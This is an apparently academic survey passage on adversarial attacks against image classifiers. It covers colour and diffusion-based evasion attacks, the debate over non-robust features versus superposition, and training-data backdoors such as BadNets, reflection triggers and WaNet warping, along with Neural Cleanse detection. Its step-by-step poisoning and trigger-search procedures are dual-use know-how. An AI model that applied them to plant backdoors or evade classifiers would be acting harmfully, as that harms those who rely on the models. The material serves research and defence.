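Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, did so with larger pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. Participants saw an original and its altered version for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen between them, and judged whether the pictures were the same. They called 4.1% of identical pairs different. The last column of the table gives the attack's success rate against a network trained to resist it.

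| Attack | Limit | Pairs judged different | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv | 0.03 | 14% | 14.8% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.06 | 42% | 30.8% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.12 | 75% | 71.1% |
| Additive | 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| Additive | 8/255 | 39% | 55.7% |
| StAdv | 0.05 | 17% | 34.7% |
| StAdv | 0.1 | 37% | 55.4% |

At 0.06, the limit in the 2019 experiments, people noticed the recolouring about as often as an additive change of 8/255, but the recolouring attack succeeded much less often. This is evidence against the earlier description of ReColorAdv's changes as imperceptible. The finding about combinations is better supported, because LPIPS distances correlated closely with human judgement across the attacks (0.94).

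In a different test of StAdv, Xiao and colleagues had shown 93 people an original picture and its altered version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the altered picture 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The two results for StAdv are compatible, since a viewer can notice that two pictures differ without knowing which one is the original.

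### Later colour attacks

After Laidlaw and Feizi, other researchers tried to make larger colour changes look natural. *ColorFool* (2019) divides a picture into regions by content and keeps colours within a natural range where people are sensitive to colour, such as on skin or in the sky. Elsewhere it tries random colours until the classifier errs, so it needs no gradients.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, took their colours from real photographs. They first built a library of typical colour distributions for 150 kinds of object and scenery. For each picture, they draw a distribution for everything it contains and combine them, weighted by area, into a target palette. They try 50 palettes on a substitute model, keep the most damaging one and refine the mapping. The whole search runs ten times. The mapping itself is

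x′ = T(x − μ) + μ′

where T is a 3 × 3 matrix, μ is the picture's average colour and μ′ is the palette's. One formula serves every pixel, so the attack falls within the functional threat model. It has only a handful of numbers to adjust where ReColorAdv has a whole grid, but it makes much larger changes.

The larger colour changes transfer better. When Yuan and colleagues computed attacks on the network ResNet-18, ReColorAdv misled that network on 98.6% of pictures but VGG-19 on only 39.9%. Natural Color Fool misled VGG-19 on 72.1%. Against ViT-S, a vision transformer, ReColorAdv succeeded on 21.4% and Natural Color Fool on 53.0%. These rates include pictures that the models misclassified without any attack, 11.4% for VGG-19 and 13.3% for ViT-S. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) makes the same general point that colour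 attacks often gain naturalness but lose transferability.

Researchers call such attacks unrestricted because they set no limit on how far each pixel value may move. An unrestricted attack is only interesting if the altered picture still looks genuine, and few researchers had tested this carefully. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people each rate 50 real and 50 altered pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against additive changes of up to 4/255. The first three attacks in the table change colours, and the others use diffusion models.

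| Attack | Success against the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv (steers a network that colours black-and-white pictures) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

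Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if the two averages differed by no more than 0.2. All six attacks exceeded that limit by a wide margin. The attack that misled the classifier most often was also the least convincing to people.

The test is severe because the raters knew they were looking for modified pictures, and attackers may need cruder changes to fool a hardened classifier than an ordinary one. ReColorAdv was not among the six, so the best evidence on its visibility is still the study by Laidlaw and colleagues.

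### Attacks with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. An attacker can turn a photograph back into a noisy state, then steer the noise removal so that the result looks natural but the classifier mislabels it. This can change texture, shape and background as well as colour. *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses the classifier's gradient to steer each step towards a label the attacker chooses, which requires full access to the classifier. Other attackers compute the gradients on a substitute model and rely on the resulting picture fooling the target classifier too.

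Chen, Cheng and colleagues removed the need for either in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (November 2026). After each denoising step, they try small changes to the diffusion model's compressed version of the picture, send the results to the target classifier and use its probabilities to choose the next change. With 720 queries per picture, they reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%. The strongest transfer attack reduced it to 17.7%.

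Earlier black-box attacks of this kind needed far more queries. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that one early method needed hundreds of thousands and a later one, Latent-HSJA, needed under 20,000. Those figures are not directly comparable with 720, because Latent-HSJA's attacker sees only the model's final label and tries to change it to a chosen label.

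Chen and colleagues also tried steering the picture towards whichever wrong label the classifier ranks highest. This lowered accuracy by a further 4.1 to 15.3 points, depending on the search method. But it can add features of that wrong class to the picture, and the more it adds, the less clear it is that the classifier is wrong. They also tried slightly changing the text description that guides the diffusion model instead. With 60 queries per step, this lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points and barely affected their measure of image quality.

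That measure is FID, which compares the statistics of altered pictures with those of real ones. Lower is better, and Chen and colleagues scored 59.6 against 72.0 for the best transfer attack. Fazlija and colleagues found that Natural Color Fool scored best of their six attacks on a measure closely related to FID, although people rated it the worst. A good score is therefore weak evidence that people would accept the pictures.

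### Would uniform changes suit physical attacks?

Laidlaw and Feizi suggested that large, uniform changes might work well on physical objects, where lighting and camera noise can obscure small pixel-level changes, but they ran no physical tests.

Existing physical attacks support the claim about size. NIST describes printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, the stickers on road signs, and ShapeShifter, which attacks object detectors with a pattern that had to survive changes in distance, angle and lighting. All of these patterns are bold enough for a camera to record, but each is placed on one object, so none is evidence for uniform changes.

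An attacker could change colours uniformly by tinting the light or putting a coloured filter over the lens, but a filter roughly multiplies each colour channel by a fixed factor. That leaves three numbers to choose, whereas ReColorAdv's grid holds 49,152. Simpler colour functions make weaker attacks. In Laidlaw and Feizi's digital tests, using a separate function for each CIELUV channel instead of one joint function raised an undefended network's accuracy under attack from 4.4% to 8.4%. The hue and saturation shift, which has two numbers to choose, misled the hardened ResNet-50 on only 14.2% of pictures.

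Changes in daylight and automatic white balance also act roughly like one colour function on the whole picture. They would disturb a uniform attack but leave a sticker's outlines intact. An attacker would have to find a function that works across many lighting conditions, and ReColorAdv fits its function to a single image. Laidlaw and Feizi's suggestion is plausible for large changes, but they give little reason to prefer uniform ones.

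In the NIST taxonomy, ReColorAdv is a white-box evasion attack on a predictive system (NISTAML.022), though not a functional attack in the glossary's sense.

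## What classifiers learn from faint statistical patterns in images

Universal perturbations, noise textures and colour functions mislead classifiers with changes that mean little to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that this happens because classifiers learn faint patterns in real photographs. Like those in the example with 10,000 features, these patterns predict the label, but an attacker can reverse them. Their main evidence comes from two experiments that changed the training images and kept the training method the same. Later researchers have questioned how much this explains, and some point instead to how networks store what they learn.

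### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a "feature" as any function f that turns an input x into a number. A feature could be a single pixel value or a measure of how furry an animal looks. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution, and write the two possible labels y as +1 and −1.

A feature is ρ-useful if it agrees with the label on average (E stands for the average over the data distribution):

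E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change δ that the threat model allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average.

A feature that is always +1 or −1 and matches the label on 95% of inputs has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An attacker who can move the feature by 0.06 lowers this to 0.84, so the feature is robustly useful. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, the scaled sum has a usefulness of 0.95, but an attacker who moves every feature by 0.06 lowers it to −0.95.

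Ilyas and colleagues worked out what adversarial training does when the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution. If the features are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance σ², so even a tiny signal gets a large weight if it varies very little. Adversarial training with a small ℓ2 limit keeps the means but replaces each variance with a larger value, where 1/λ grows with the attacker's limit:

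σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

In a two-class example, one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and a fainter one has mean 0.1 and variance 0.0025. Both means change sign in the other class. Alone, the first feature gives the right label 84.1% of the time and the faint one 97.7%. Ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 40. The classifier is then right 98.7% of the time, but an attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 0.2 cuts this to 9.0%. Adversarial training with 1/λ = 0.1 changes the weights to 0.84 and 0.85, so the classifier relies much less on the faint feature, which is the more accurate of the two. Accuracy falls to 86.4% on ordinary inputs but stays at 79.3% under the same attack.

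### Training data without the non-robust features

For their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues wanted a version of CIFAR-10 in which only robust features predict the label. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. Take a training image and record the output of the network's last layer before the label.
2. Pick another training image at random, whatever its label.
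3. Adjust the second image by gradient descent until the network's output for it matches the recorded one.
4. Save the adjusted image with the first image's label.

Because the starting image is random, anything left over from it is unrelated to the saved label. The patterns that do predict the label are the ones the adversarially trained network responds to. The team then trained new networks in the ordinary way on these images and tested them on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

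| Training | No attack | ℓ2 limit 0.25 | ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images filtered with an adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The first two rows differ only in the data, so the data must account for some of the vulnerability. The third row shows that filtering alone does not make a network robust. But at the larger limit, the filtered images preserved less than a third of the robustness of adversarial training. Some robustness was lost because filtered images differ from ordinary ones. At the smaller limit, accuracy was 62.5% on filtered test images and about 48% on ordinary ones.

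### Training on images with the wrong labels

In the second experiment, only non-robust features predicted the label. For each training image, the team chose a wrong class, computed a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5 that made an ordinary classifier choose that class, and saved the altered image with the wrong label. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled.

In one version, the wrong class was random, and in the other it was always the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". The second version is harsher because the visible shape of a dog now reliably predicts "frog". A network that learned visible shapes would get almost every ordinary test image wrong.

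| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine groups of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images with correct labels, where guessing would score 10%, the network trained on next-class labels gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the next class 16.2% of the time. When the team computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the new network trained on the resulting images gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5% of the time, so it had learned the visible shapes.

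A network could learn to recognise real frogs from these images only if the perturbations towards "frog" contained something that real frogs also have. This is the strongest evidence that attacks can exploit real regularities in the data.

The version with random labels is weaker evidence, because a perturbation can also slightly change a robust feature. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels are uncorrelated with this feature, but an attack that moves it by 0.1 towards each assigned label creates a small correlation that a network can learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in this version to robust features. Next-class labels avoid the problem, because the robust features still predict the wrong class.

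If separately trained networks learn many of the same non-robust features, as Tsipras and colleagues had suggested, that would also explain why attacks transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the next-class images, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often misled the kinds that scored higher on ordinary test images. This correlation rests on only five points, but it is in the predicted direction. The same reasoning would explain why decision boundaries near different images share directions, and it fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that universal perturbations act as features.

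### Predictive patterns at different frequencies

Some predictive patterns that people overlook are in an image's fine detail. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, with low frequencies carrying broad areas of light and colour and high frequencies carrying fine texture. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on pictures with most of these waves removed. With only the highest frequencies left, the pictures were almost invisible to people, yet accuracy was above 50%. With only the lowest left, they looked like blobs of colour, and accuracy was above 30%.

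Yin and colleagues also added waves of a single frequency and fixed strength to test images and recorded the errors at each frequency. Ordinary networks were sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted high-frequency waves much better than an ordinary network did, but resisted the lowest-frequency waves somewhat worse. Perturbations computed against the ordinary network contained more high-frequency detail than natural images do, while those computed against the adversarially trained network had a mix of frequencies similar to that of natural images.

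These results fit the idea that adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint detail. The adversarially trained network was more accurate than the ordinary one on images with speckle noise (81.8% against 70.4%) but less accurate on foggy images (72.6% against 90.0%), since fog mainly changes the low frequencies.

But non-robust features are not limited to high frequencies. Developers had proposed JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, as a defence, and it failed. Yin and colleagues explain that the ordinary network had weaknesses at nearly every frequency, so an attacker can use the ones that compression leaves. Frequency is also a poor guide to which training will help. When the team trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity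 and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its architecture and training method as well as on the data set.

Yin and colleagues' waves can serve as an attack that needs no knowledge of the model. Adding certain single waves with an ℓ2 norm of 24 cut ImageNet accuracy below 10%, though people could still recognise the pictures. The waves' ℓ2 norm was at least three times that of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal perturbations, so they are much easier to see.

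### Perturbations from which a network learns nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also mislead a network without using any pattern that helps to classify real images. The method adds a term to the usual loss:

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y) over ten other networks fᵢ

The first part pushes the target network f towards the wrong label t. The second keeps the ten other networks at the correct label y, which discourages changes that would also move them towards t. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with next-class labels. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled images gave ordinary test images the correct label and how often it gave them the next class.

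| Attack on a CIFAR-10 network | Misleads the target | Transfers to a new network | Correct label after training | Next class after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 limit 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 limit 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

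Nakkiran's perturbations misled the target almost every time, but they hardly transferred, and a network that trained on them learned only the visible shapes.

Nakkiran also built a data set that should have no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a ResNet-18 that had fitted 99.9% of the training labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Fitting the mislabelled examples had distorted its decision boundary. A network trained for only one pass over the data was robust.

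Nakkiran also objects to the definition of non-robust features. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust function that matches it on all natural inputs and differs only at points just outside them. Every data set therefore has non-robust features in the formal sense, so we learn little about a data set from knowing that it has them.

The team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had claimed only that many adversarial examples exploit useful features, and that repairing flaws in networks will therefore not remove the problem. They noted that the black and white images cause problems only with label noise or overfitting, and that their account of transfer predicts the perturbations that neither transfer nor teach a network anything. They also accepted that their experiments capture non-robust features more precisely than their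 formal definition does.

The reply defends their main claim, and the original paper had already allowed for other causes. Engstrom and colleagues also stress in the reply that networks learn the non-robust patterns in preference to the visible ones, citing the 43.7% against 16.2%. This point is less secure, because the order was reversed, at 23.7% against 40.4%, when Nakkiran repeated the experiment with the standard ℓ∞ attack. The preference therefore depends on the attack and its size.

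Nakkiran pointed out that the relabelling result also works in reverse. If every training image is perturbed towards the next class but keeps its correct label, a network trained on those images will tend to mislabel ordinary images.

### Do the features help other kinds of training?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a pattern counts as useful only if it helps under several ways of learning, because even a meaningless backdoor trigger helps a classifier that has learned to expect it. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three use no labels. Contrastive learning matches different views of one picture, masked modelling fills in hidden parts, and diffusion models remove noise. They then trained a simple classifier on each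 network's internal representation and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images.

For the worst of the four methods, this ratio was 0.791 on the robust images and 0.307 on the non-robust ones. In Ilyas and colleagues' figures for training with labels alone, the two kinds of image were almost equally useful (0.854 and 0.823). Adversarial examples also transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

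Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that suit one kind of training. This does not refute Ilyas and colleagues, who defined and tested usefulness by agreement with the label. But it limits how well these features explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because two networks trained on the same photographs may not share the same weakness.

Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, a network trained on the robust images with labels kept 18.9% accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, close to the original 21.9%. At an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, the best accuracy was about 12%, and the worst of the four training methods kept 0.23%. The robust images give some protection against the kind of change used to make them and little beyond that.

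### Networks that store more features than they have dimensions

A rival explanation starts inside the network. A layer describes each input with n numbers, and many researchers who study the inner workings of networks treat a feature as a direction in that n-dimensional space. At most n directions can be perpendicular to one another. If most features are absent from any given input, a network can store many more than n by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Reading one feature then picks up traces of the others:

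reading of feature j = aⱼ + sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, a vector of length one. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the traces stay small, but an attacker can activate many features at once. If 400 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2.

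*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that vulnerability rises with the number of features stored per dimension in small networks, but made only tentative claims about how far this applies in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when the features are rarer. Across 30 levels of rarity, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, with a dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so superposition and robustness affect each other.

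Nobody can directly count the features in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a few active entries from a large dictionary, on ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. Projected gradient descent attacks raised the average number of active entries in the last layer from 126 to 351. Both measures are indirect, and Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in ResNet-18 to test whether doing so affected robustness.

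Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism more exactly. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct label is the class with the largest total. They could therefore check that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the right one. For a network that compresses the input with a matrix W and scores each class c with a vector w_c, the best perturbation from class j to class k is

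δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The perturbations that projected gradient descent found pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

How often attacks transferred between networks depended on how the inputs were correlated. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way, 98% transferred.

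Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and checked whether the overlaps between class vectors predicted how an attack changes the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The narrowest network classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, against 89.3% for the widest, so the overlaps explain attacks best in networks that are too inaccurate for most uses. Strong weight decay, a common way of keeping a network's weights small, also raised the correlation, to 0.79.

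In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to join the two accounts. Elimadi used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 strong features standing in for robust ones and 70 weak features for non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of rarity tested, whereas ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. With fewer features, the network had less superposition. However, the weak features were 30 times smaller, so leaving one out adds about 900 times less to the squared error that the network minimises. The network also had no labels to predict. The result shows that the two accounts are compatible, but not that real networks work this way.

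### Evidence that separates the two accounts

Constructed examples show that either cause can make a classifier vulnerable without the other. In the example with 10,000 features, the attack works on every classifier that relies on them, so extra dimensions would not help. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, the attack never changes which class has the most evidence, and networks fail only when they have to compress.

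For photographs, the evidence for the data account is more direct. Ilyas and colleagues made an ordinary network partly robust by changing only its training images, and they found that a network could learn real classes from perturbations alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that such perturbations carry overlapping combinations of useful features, which would also explain the learning, but they did not test this. Nakkiran's perturbations, by contrast, exploit something specific to one network, which could be interference. Li and colleagues' results show that the training method determines whether an attack transfers, so the data do not explain everything.

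We cannot decide between the accounts from transfer alone, because networks trained on similar photographs should share both predictive patterns and overlaps between features. In Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers, the overlaps were very similar across random initializations.

The two accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to how the feature relates to the label and to the changes an attacker may make. Stevinson and colleagues' account implies that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it in a direction of its own. A good test would vary only the amount of superposition, with the photographs and accuracy held fixed, and measure robustness. The vision transformer experiments come closest, but accuracy fell as the layer narrowed, and the main measurements covered only the final layer. Until such a test succeeds,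 the data account has better support for ordinary image classifiers, with superposition as a plausible contributor.

In the NIST taxonomy, the perturbations of Ilyas and colleagues are white-box evasion (NISTAML.022). They are not functional attacks, because each is fitted to a single image. Planting the perturbed images in a training set with correct labels is clean-label poisoning (NISTAML.012).

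## Backdoor triggers spread across the whole image

An attacker who controls part of the training data can teach a classifier a backdoor trigger instead of searching for a pattern it has already learned. The first triggers were small, fixed patches. Later attackers replaced the patch with a rule that changes the whole image, such as adding a faint reflection or slightly warping the image. These triggers get past several defences that work against patches.

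### The fixed patch of BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. The customer accepts the network if it is accurate enough on private pictures, so the attacker has to keep its accuracy on ordinary pictures high.

They began with handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary images. They added copies of some training images with the pixel switched on and labelled each copy as the next digit up. The trained network misread more than 99% of test digits with the pixel as the next digit up. Its error rate on ordinary digits was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a network trained without the altered images. The attack worked even when triggered images made up 10% of the training data.

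With US road signs, the trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, and the attackers labelled stop signs that carried it as speed limit signs. Depending on the sticker's design, the networks classified 90.3% to 94.2% of these stop signs as speed limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The team also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow note on it, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. Eykholt and colleagues had to compute a sticker pattern that would mislead a network without a backdoor, whereas a backdoor attacker can pick any sticker and train the network to respond to it.

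The backdoor partly survived retraining. When the team retrained the last layers of a poisoned US network to read Swedish signs, the trigger sticker lowered its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. In a network built from a clean US one, the same sticker lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

Anyone who looks through the training data can spot a BadNets attack, because it contains stop signs with yellow squares and the wrong label. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels. Vassilev and colleagues consider this more realistic, but note that it typically takes more poisoned examples. The network can classify these pictures from their ordinary content, so it learns a weaker link between the trigger and the label.

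### Reflections with correct labels

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, used a trigger that occurs in ordinary photographs, the faint second scene that appears when someone takes a picture through glass. They model it as

x′ = x + (r ⊗ k)

where x is the original picture, r is a picture of another scene, and ⊗ k stands for a filter that imitates the optics. The filter takes one of three forms. It can dim the second scene to between 5% and 40% of its brightness, blur it as if it were out of focus, or produce two shifted copies, as thick glass does. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.50 and the reflected scene has 0.80 at the same place, dimming the scene to 25% gives 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.70.

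Some scenes work much better than others, so Liu and colleagues searched for good ones:

1. Collect 5,000 candidate scenes from a public image collection and pick 200 at random.
2. Add each of the 200 to one training picture and train a network on the result.
3. Score each scene by how many test pictures from other classes it pushes into the target class. Give every unused scene the median score, so that it has a chance of entering the next round.
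4. Keep the 200 scenes with the highest scores and repeat.

The search found effective scenes within nine rounds. Liu and colleagues ran it once, on German road signs, and used the same 200 scenes to attack every other data set. They added reflections to 20% of the pictures in the target class, at most 3.27% of the whole training set, without changing any labels.

| Data set | Share of all training data poisoned | Attack success | Accuracy, honest network | Accuracy, poisoned network |
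|---|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs | 3.16% | 91.7% | 87.4% | 86.3% |
| Belgian road signs | 2.31% | 85.7% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Chinese road signs | 0.91% | 91.7% | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Faces | 0.57% | 81.3% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Twelve ImageNet classes | 3.27% | 82.1% | 91.8% | 90.3% |

The BadNets patch succeeded only 11% to 43% of the time in the same tests. Gu and colleagues had reported over 90% for BadNets on road signs, so this comparison may be unfair to it.

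The reflection backdoor was also hard to remove. Liu and colleagues retrained the last layer of each poisoned network on clean pictures. The success rate of an earlier clean-label attack fell from 78.3% to 20% after one pass over the data, while that of the reflection attack was still above 60% after fifteen. A defender who knew that the trigger was a reflection could use software that removes reflections from photographs, but this lowered the success rate only from 91.7% to 85.0%.

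Such a trigger might not stay secret. According to the NIST glossary, a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it will go off by accident and make users suspicious. Reflections, however, are common in photographs. The poisoned networks lost little accuracy on ordinary test pictures, perhaps because those pictures contained few reflections, or because the networks had learned the 200 chosen scenes rather than reflections in general.

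### Slight warping

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, add nothing to the picture. They shift its pixels slightly, as StAdv does, but with one fixed pattern of shifts for every picture. They make the pattern as follows:

1. Lay a 4 × 4 grid of control points over the picture and give each point a random shift.
2. Scale the shifts to a chosen average size. On pictures 32 pixels wide, the typical shift is a fraction of a pixel.
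3. Interpolate smoothly between the control points, so that every pixel has a shift.
4. Cut back any shift that would take a value from outside the picture.

Nguyen and Tran then warped 10% of the training pictures and gave them the target label. The resulting networks were accurate and responded to the trigger, but they had learned small pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp, and a standard defence detected them. Nguyen and Tran fixed this by warping a further 20% of the pictures with a randomly disturbed version of the pattern and keeping their correct labels. This "noise mode" teaches the network to respond to one particular warp and ignore others.

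| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Success of the chosen warp | Accuracy, pictures with other warps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 99.6% | 93.6% |
| German road signs | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| Faces, eight classes | 79.0% | 99.3% | 76.7% |

The choice of warp hardly affects the attack's success rate. Eight random patterns on CIFAR-10 averaged 99.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The attack also worked on photographs of a screen. The team used a phone to photograph 50 warped and 50 ordinary pictures on a screen, and the attack succeeded on 96% of the warped ones.

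Nguyen and Tran tested whether people notice the triggers by explaining each attack to 40 participants and asking them to sort 25 genuine and 25 altered road signs. Participants mistook 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They mistook only 2.3% of the signs with reflections, which weakens Liu and colleagues' description of their attack as stealthy. However, the test is harsh because people who check training data don't usually know what to look for.

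The reflection attack only requires the attacker to slip altered pictures into someone else's training data, whereas Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker runs the whole training process and hands over the finished network. Their method alters 30% of the pictures.

### Why NIST calls these triggers functional

Vassilev and colleagues give the reflection attack as an example of a functional trigger. Warping also fits their description because it spreads over the whole image. Both attacks meet the glossary's definition too, because each applies one rule to every input. In the reflection attack, the attacker optimises the rule on a set of data by selecting the 200 scenes. The warp is chosen at random, once for the whole set, and is not optimised.

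The definition does not separate these triggers cleanly from older ones. Putting a yellow square on a sign also applies one rule to every input, but the taxonomy treats the BadNets patch as a fixed trigger. Neither reflections nor warping is functional in Laidlaw and Feizi's sense, because both can change two pixels of the same colour by different amounts.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who receives a finished network can try to work out the trigger from the network alone. The best-known method comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*. For each label, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to any picture. A backdoor provides a shortcut to the target label, so the patch for that label should be much smaller than the rest. To decide what counts as much smaller, the defender computes

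anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. An index above 2 for an unusually small patch indicates a backdoor.

Suppose a network has five labels and the patches have sizes 90, 95, 100, 105 and 20. The median is 95, the distances from it are 5, 0, 5, 10 and 75, and their median is 5. The last label has an index of 75 / (1.4826 × 5) = 10.1. The defender can then retrain the network to ignore the reconstructed trigger, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes. The search takes time proportional to the number of labels, so it is slow for networks with many labels.

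The method assumes that one small patch can reproduce the trigger's effect. No such patch can reproduce a warp, because the change at each pixel depends on the picture around it, so the search returns a patch about as large as those for the other labels. If the fifth size in the example were 85 instead of 20, its index would be 1.3 and the network would pass. Nguyen and Tran's networks passed on all four data sets, and so did Liu and colleagues' poisoned network for German road signs. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that large triggers are a problem even when they are the same in every image.

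But using a functional trigger is not enough to escape detection. Neural Cleanse caught the networks trained on warped images without the noise mode, and the patch it found was a few scattered points. The networks had learned a small fixed pattern from the warp. Neural Cleanse's result depends on what the network learned, so an attacker has to control that as well as the trigger.

Trigger reconstruction can also raise false alarms, because networks without backdoors have universal perturbations too. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse found a patch that worked almost perfectly for an unpoisoned class. On CIFAR-10, the patch for "airplane" looked like an airplane. To catch such cases, *EX-RAY* (2021) discards a reconstructed trigger if it consists mostly of the target class's own features. It correctly kept a trigger reconstructed from a network with a reflection backdoor, because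 that trigger shared few features with the target class, "airplane". So reconstruction sometimes works on functional triggers.

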